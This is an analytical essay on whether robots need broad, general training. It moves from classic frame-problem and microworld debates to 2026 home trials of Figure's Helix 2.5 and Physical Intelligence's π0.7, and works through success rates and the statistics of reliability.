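In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy considered the narrow problem of stating what stays the same essentially solved by methods such as circumscription, but the broader problem of finding the relevant facts in time was still unsolved. McCarthy also acknowledged that programs for a limited domain perform well because they are specialised, a limitation AI researchers called brittleness. Such a program could start drawing false conclusions when given additional true facts. The driving network whose input included the brake light had a similar weakness, because this extra input was accurate but made it drive worse.

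Neural networks avoid R2D1's delay because a typical robot policy does about the same amount of calculation for every action and never works through a list of consequences. Such a policy can still fail as R1 did, by leaving out something that matters. The pen policy that closed its gripper at the old height had camera images of the new table but didn't use them properly. It had learned what to ignore from its training data rather than from a programmer, and an engineer can't read what it learned as easily as a list of axioms.

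Dennett was also sceptical about giving a robot a stock of standard situations with a prepared response to each. The designer solves the problem in advance, and when events depart from the script, the robot behaves like an insect following a fixed routine. This fairly describes Goldberg's gripper after a factory changes the part. Dennett suggested that people, who also lack perfect foresight, stay out of trouble partly by remembering other people's mistakes and checking their progress often. Engineers can build frequent checks into a narrow robot, even if they can't give it common sense.

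### From simple worlds to the everyday one

A natural plan for building a broad robot is to get everything working in a simple world, then add complications one by one. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that this plan had failed. They discussed programs such as SHRDLU, which obeyed typed commands about a simulated table of blocks. Researchers at MIT had hoped to make such "microworlds" gradually more realistic and then join them together.

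The brothers objected that everyday life doesn't consist of microworlds. A business or a theatre makes sense only to someone who already understands a great deal about what people want and why. A program about blocks contains none of this understanding, and adding programs about cups and doors doesn't supply it. They suggested that common sense might be know-how, the ability to act suitably in a vast number of particular cases, rather than a body of facts that anyone could write down.

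Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, extended the criticism to Brooks. He granted that Brooks's robots were an important advance because they worked without an internal model of the world. But they responded only to a few fixed features their sensors could pick up, so the designer had decided beforehand what could be relevant. In Dreyfus's view, Brooks had avoided the frame problem without solving it.

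Avoiding the problem is enough for someone who only wants clean floors. Dreyfus criticises the claim that success in a simple setting is a step towards human intelligence, and a robot vacuum cleaner is useful whether or not that claim is true. His criticism does apply to a company that shows a robot tidying the company's own showroom and promises a household servant. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the same point on practical grounds. Laboratories usually limit the objects, the workspace, the length of the task and the people involved, so a good result there doesn't establish that a robot is fit for wider use.

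Seymour Papert, a leader of the microworld research, had answered an early version of Dreyfus's criticism in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. The complaint was fair, and later progress has strengthened it. Language models now discuss business, theatre and kitchens competently, which the brothers' account of the 1988 impasse gave little reason to expect. Researchers achieved this by training neural networks on an enormous variety of text, not by joining microworlds together, and their method is closer to the brothers' idea of know-how than to SHRDLU. Researchers are now testing the same approach in robots, and the evidence on it matters more than the old dispute.

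### Where narrow robots are enough

These arguments don't show that every robot needs to be broad. For the parcel robot, there are several simpler options. The warehouse could pad the shelves, or install them only at the three release heights, which would remove nine of the twelve disturbances. The designer could instead add a fourth response, in which the robot keeps hold of the parcel and calls for help. This response has the same outcome for every shelf, including any that nobody expected, so the robot doesn't need to know what has gone wrong.

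Stopping is acceptable if the robot can reach a stable state, a person can come to help, and the delay does little harm. A stationary arm holding a parcel meets these conditions easily, unlike a humanoid halfway down a staircase or a driverless taxi at a busy junction.

Many jobs never require broader judgement. A machine that turns identical castings to a known angle does not need to process information about what they are for, and the ability to fold shirts as well would not in itself make a model better at the job. But if the factory changes its castings every week, a broad model may save engineers a lot of work adapting the robot, even if it is no more reliable on any one casting.

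Restriction is hardest to apply in homes. Warehouse managers can tell workers to stay off the robots' floor, but a family won't keep its toys in marked places for a robot. Nor does it have a technician nearby. Gammelli and colleagues point out that robots in such places can't depend on continuous human supervision to handle every unexpected situation. The case for broader robots therefore depends heavily on how well robots now perform in unfamiliar homes.

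### Thirty homes

In September 2026 Figure, a California company that makes humanoid robots, published a test of its model Helix 2.5 in 30 homes its robots had never entered. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots completed 56% of trials.

*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026), from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, describes the rules. Figure rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no data in them beforehand. Staff chose toys, towels and bedding that were absent from the data used to teach the chores, and an AI model and human reviewers checked this. To pass, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold the towels completely and place them in a basket, or pull the pillows and covers to the top third of the bed and smooth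 them, depending on the chore. A partly finished job earned no credit, and the robot failed the trial if a person intervened even once for safety.

These strict rules make the result more informative than a video of a successful run. According to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the evaluation was blind and the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 52% to 61%. They probably weren't fully independent, because each home hosted an average of 14 trials, and a narrow bedroom or a dark carpet could cause several failures in a row.

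Figure tested the model in new homes with new objects, but had already taught it all three chores with data from other places. Figure therefore combined a tightly restricted task with an almost unrestricted environment, much as Brooks did with his can-collecting robot. The test measured how well trained behaviour carries over to another home, but not what the robot would do if someone asked it to clear up broken glass.

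Figure's designers have also chosen not to restrict the robot's inputs and outputs. *Introducing Helix 02* describes the previous model, whose policy received images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips, and measurements from the whole body. The policy controlled every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers. Nobody could count that robot's possible policies as we did for a robot with three yes/no sensors, so the evidence for its reliability has to come from trials.

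A family would probably not accept the present success rate from a machine it had paid for. If the three chores were equally hard and their outcomes independent, the robot would complete all three in only about 18% of homes. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026) reports that the robot is also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video. In another scene, it missed its grip on the last toy, changed its angle and tried again without help, which a fixed sequence of motions couldn't have done.

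### What broad training contributes

Figure ran a comparison that bears directly on whether breadth makes a robot more reliable. It had trained Helix 2.5 on Index, a large collection of recordings of human behaviour, before teaching it the chores. It then trained the same kind of network on the same chore data without Index, using the same training method and evaluation. The second network's success rate in the 30 homes was 9%.

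Since only the earlier training differed, the recordings very probably caused the improvement from 9% to 56%. But the experiment compared a huge amount of varied data with none, so it doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. To separate them, Figure would have to train one model on recordings from a few homes and another on the same number of hours from thousands of homes. The smaller cup-lifting experiment with wide-angle cameras suggests that variety itself matters.

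The network without Index is also a weak baseline, because it had learned the chores in one set of places and Figure tested it in others. A designer who believed in restriction would have trained it in the home where it was going to work. Figure had done roughly this with Helix 02, which needed data from the site itself. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's single-site success rate while working in 30 new homes and using half as much data for the chores. This is impressive because Helix 2.5 did it without the advantage of a familiar place. However, the two models differ in more than their data, and the comparison doesn't show how much better Helix 2.5 would do with an hour of practice in each home.

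As training data grows, it also becomes harder to establish what is new to a robot. Figure reports that no chore in the test made up more than 1.9% of the Index data, but that could still be a lot of practice. The company says it now collects about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or some 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's recordings would be nearly 1,000 hours.

### One model against several specialists

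The company Physical Intelligence trained specialist models that each practised one job by trial and error: folding laundry, making espresso or building boxes. Its paper *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model succeeded about as often as the specialists in all of these jobs and worked at the same speed or faster.

The experiment shows that one model can hold several specialists' skills without getting noticeably worse at any of them. But π0.7 learned partly from recordings of those specialists at work, so the experiment doesn't show that a company could have skipped them. It also doesn't show that learning to make espresso makes a model better at folding shirts.

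Physical Intelligence also found that training on all its data together, without further information about each recording, gave poor results. If half the recordings show a person folding a shirt quickly and neatly, and the other half show a robot folding it slowly and badly, a network that imitates them all learns a mixture of the two. The company therefore labelled the recordings with their speed and quality, the robot's type of control, and pictures of the intended result. An operator can then ask for fast, high-quality work, and the model draws on the bad examples without copying their faults. The varied data helped once the model could tell the examples apart. Its inability to do so without the labels was a form of partial observability.

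π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives the success rate as 80%. This equalled the rate of human operators who had an average of 375 hours' experience in steering robots and were trying the task with these arms for the first time. The comparison is a fair test of adaptability. For a laundry, though, a better opponent would be an operator or a policy that had practised on the arms for a week, and one failed shirt in five would need a person standing by.

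### General models in narrow jobs

The companies that build general models often sell them for restricted work. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), each developer uploads data from its own application and fine-tunes a model on it, training it further for that job. The company presents broad training as a way to reduce the data and effort each new job requires, and the developer still decides what the robot is for.

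*GEN-1* (2026), from the robotics company Generalist, reports the highest success rate among the recent results. The model averaged 99% on a set of simple physical tasks where earlier models reached 64%, with only one hour of robot data for each task. This suggests that a broadly trained model can become very good at a small job after little practice. It doesn't show that broad models outperform specialised ones, because the earlier models weren't necessarily narrow.

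Even with a 99% success rate, a robot that packs 150 items an hour would make about 12 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, leaving work for people. One company that packs orders with fine-tuned π models still has a remote team that intervenes when the robots get stuck. In a testimonial published by Physical Intelligence, the company says that the newer model has raised success rates and reduced the team's fatigue. Like Waymo, the company combines a capable policy with a limited job and people who can help when needed.

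Fine-tuning changes the same numbers in the network that store the model's other skills, so a model that learns to pack boxes may get worse at folding shirts. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting. Losing that skill matters little to a warehouse that only packs boxes, but the warehouse can't assume its tuned model will handle surprises as well as the general model did in someone else's tests. It also has to test the tuned model again on its own boxes.

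Companies can reduce forgetting by mixing old data with the new, and π0.7 is an attempt to avoid separate tuning. For now, the results support broad training much more strongly than giving a robot a broad job. A model trained on data from thousands of kitchens may well be the best starting point for a robot that will work in a single kitchen.

### Understanding the job and doing it

A robot can fail because it misjudges what to do, or because it can't carry out the right action accurately. More general knowledge helps mainly with the first problem. Some robot models both choose the action and control the movement. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2025 and ran in homes it hadn't been trained in, first infers the next step in words, such as "pick up the mitten", and then produces the commands for the joints.

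Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on a task for which it had no demonstrations, putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. Given only that instruction, the robot made some false starts and completed part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company later trained a planner on such coaching sessions, and the robot could then work without the coach.

In an early version of the experiment, the robot succeeded with the fryer only 5% of the time. A researcher, Shi, spent about half an hour improving the explanation of the task, and the rate rose to 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can figure out tasks it was never taught*. Better wording can't make an arm more precise, so the arm must already have been able to make most of the movements, and the obstacle was turning a request into suitable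 steps. But the fryer wasn't completely unfamiliar. The researchers searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing one, as well as related data from a different arm.

Plugging a cable into a power strip is the opposite case. The robot needs almost no judgement about what the person wants, but it can fail by being a few millimetres off. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with fine work suggests that a model with more general knowledge wouldn't necessarily do better. A fixture that holds the socket still, or a sensor that measures the force on the plug, might help more than training on another thousand hours of household video.

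For a driverless taxi at the scene of a fire, interpreting the situation is usually harder than acting on it, because steering round a fire engine is easy. On a fixed production line with known parts, neither may be difficult, and the engineers can concentrate on speed, wear and cost.

Household chores require some of each, as well as endurance. Suppose Helix 2.5 tidied 56% of living rooms, its overall rate, with 14 toys in each room and an equal, independent chance of missing each toy. It would then miss about one toy in 25. To tidy 99 rooms out of 100, it could miss only about one toy in 1,400.
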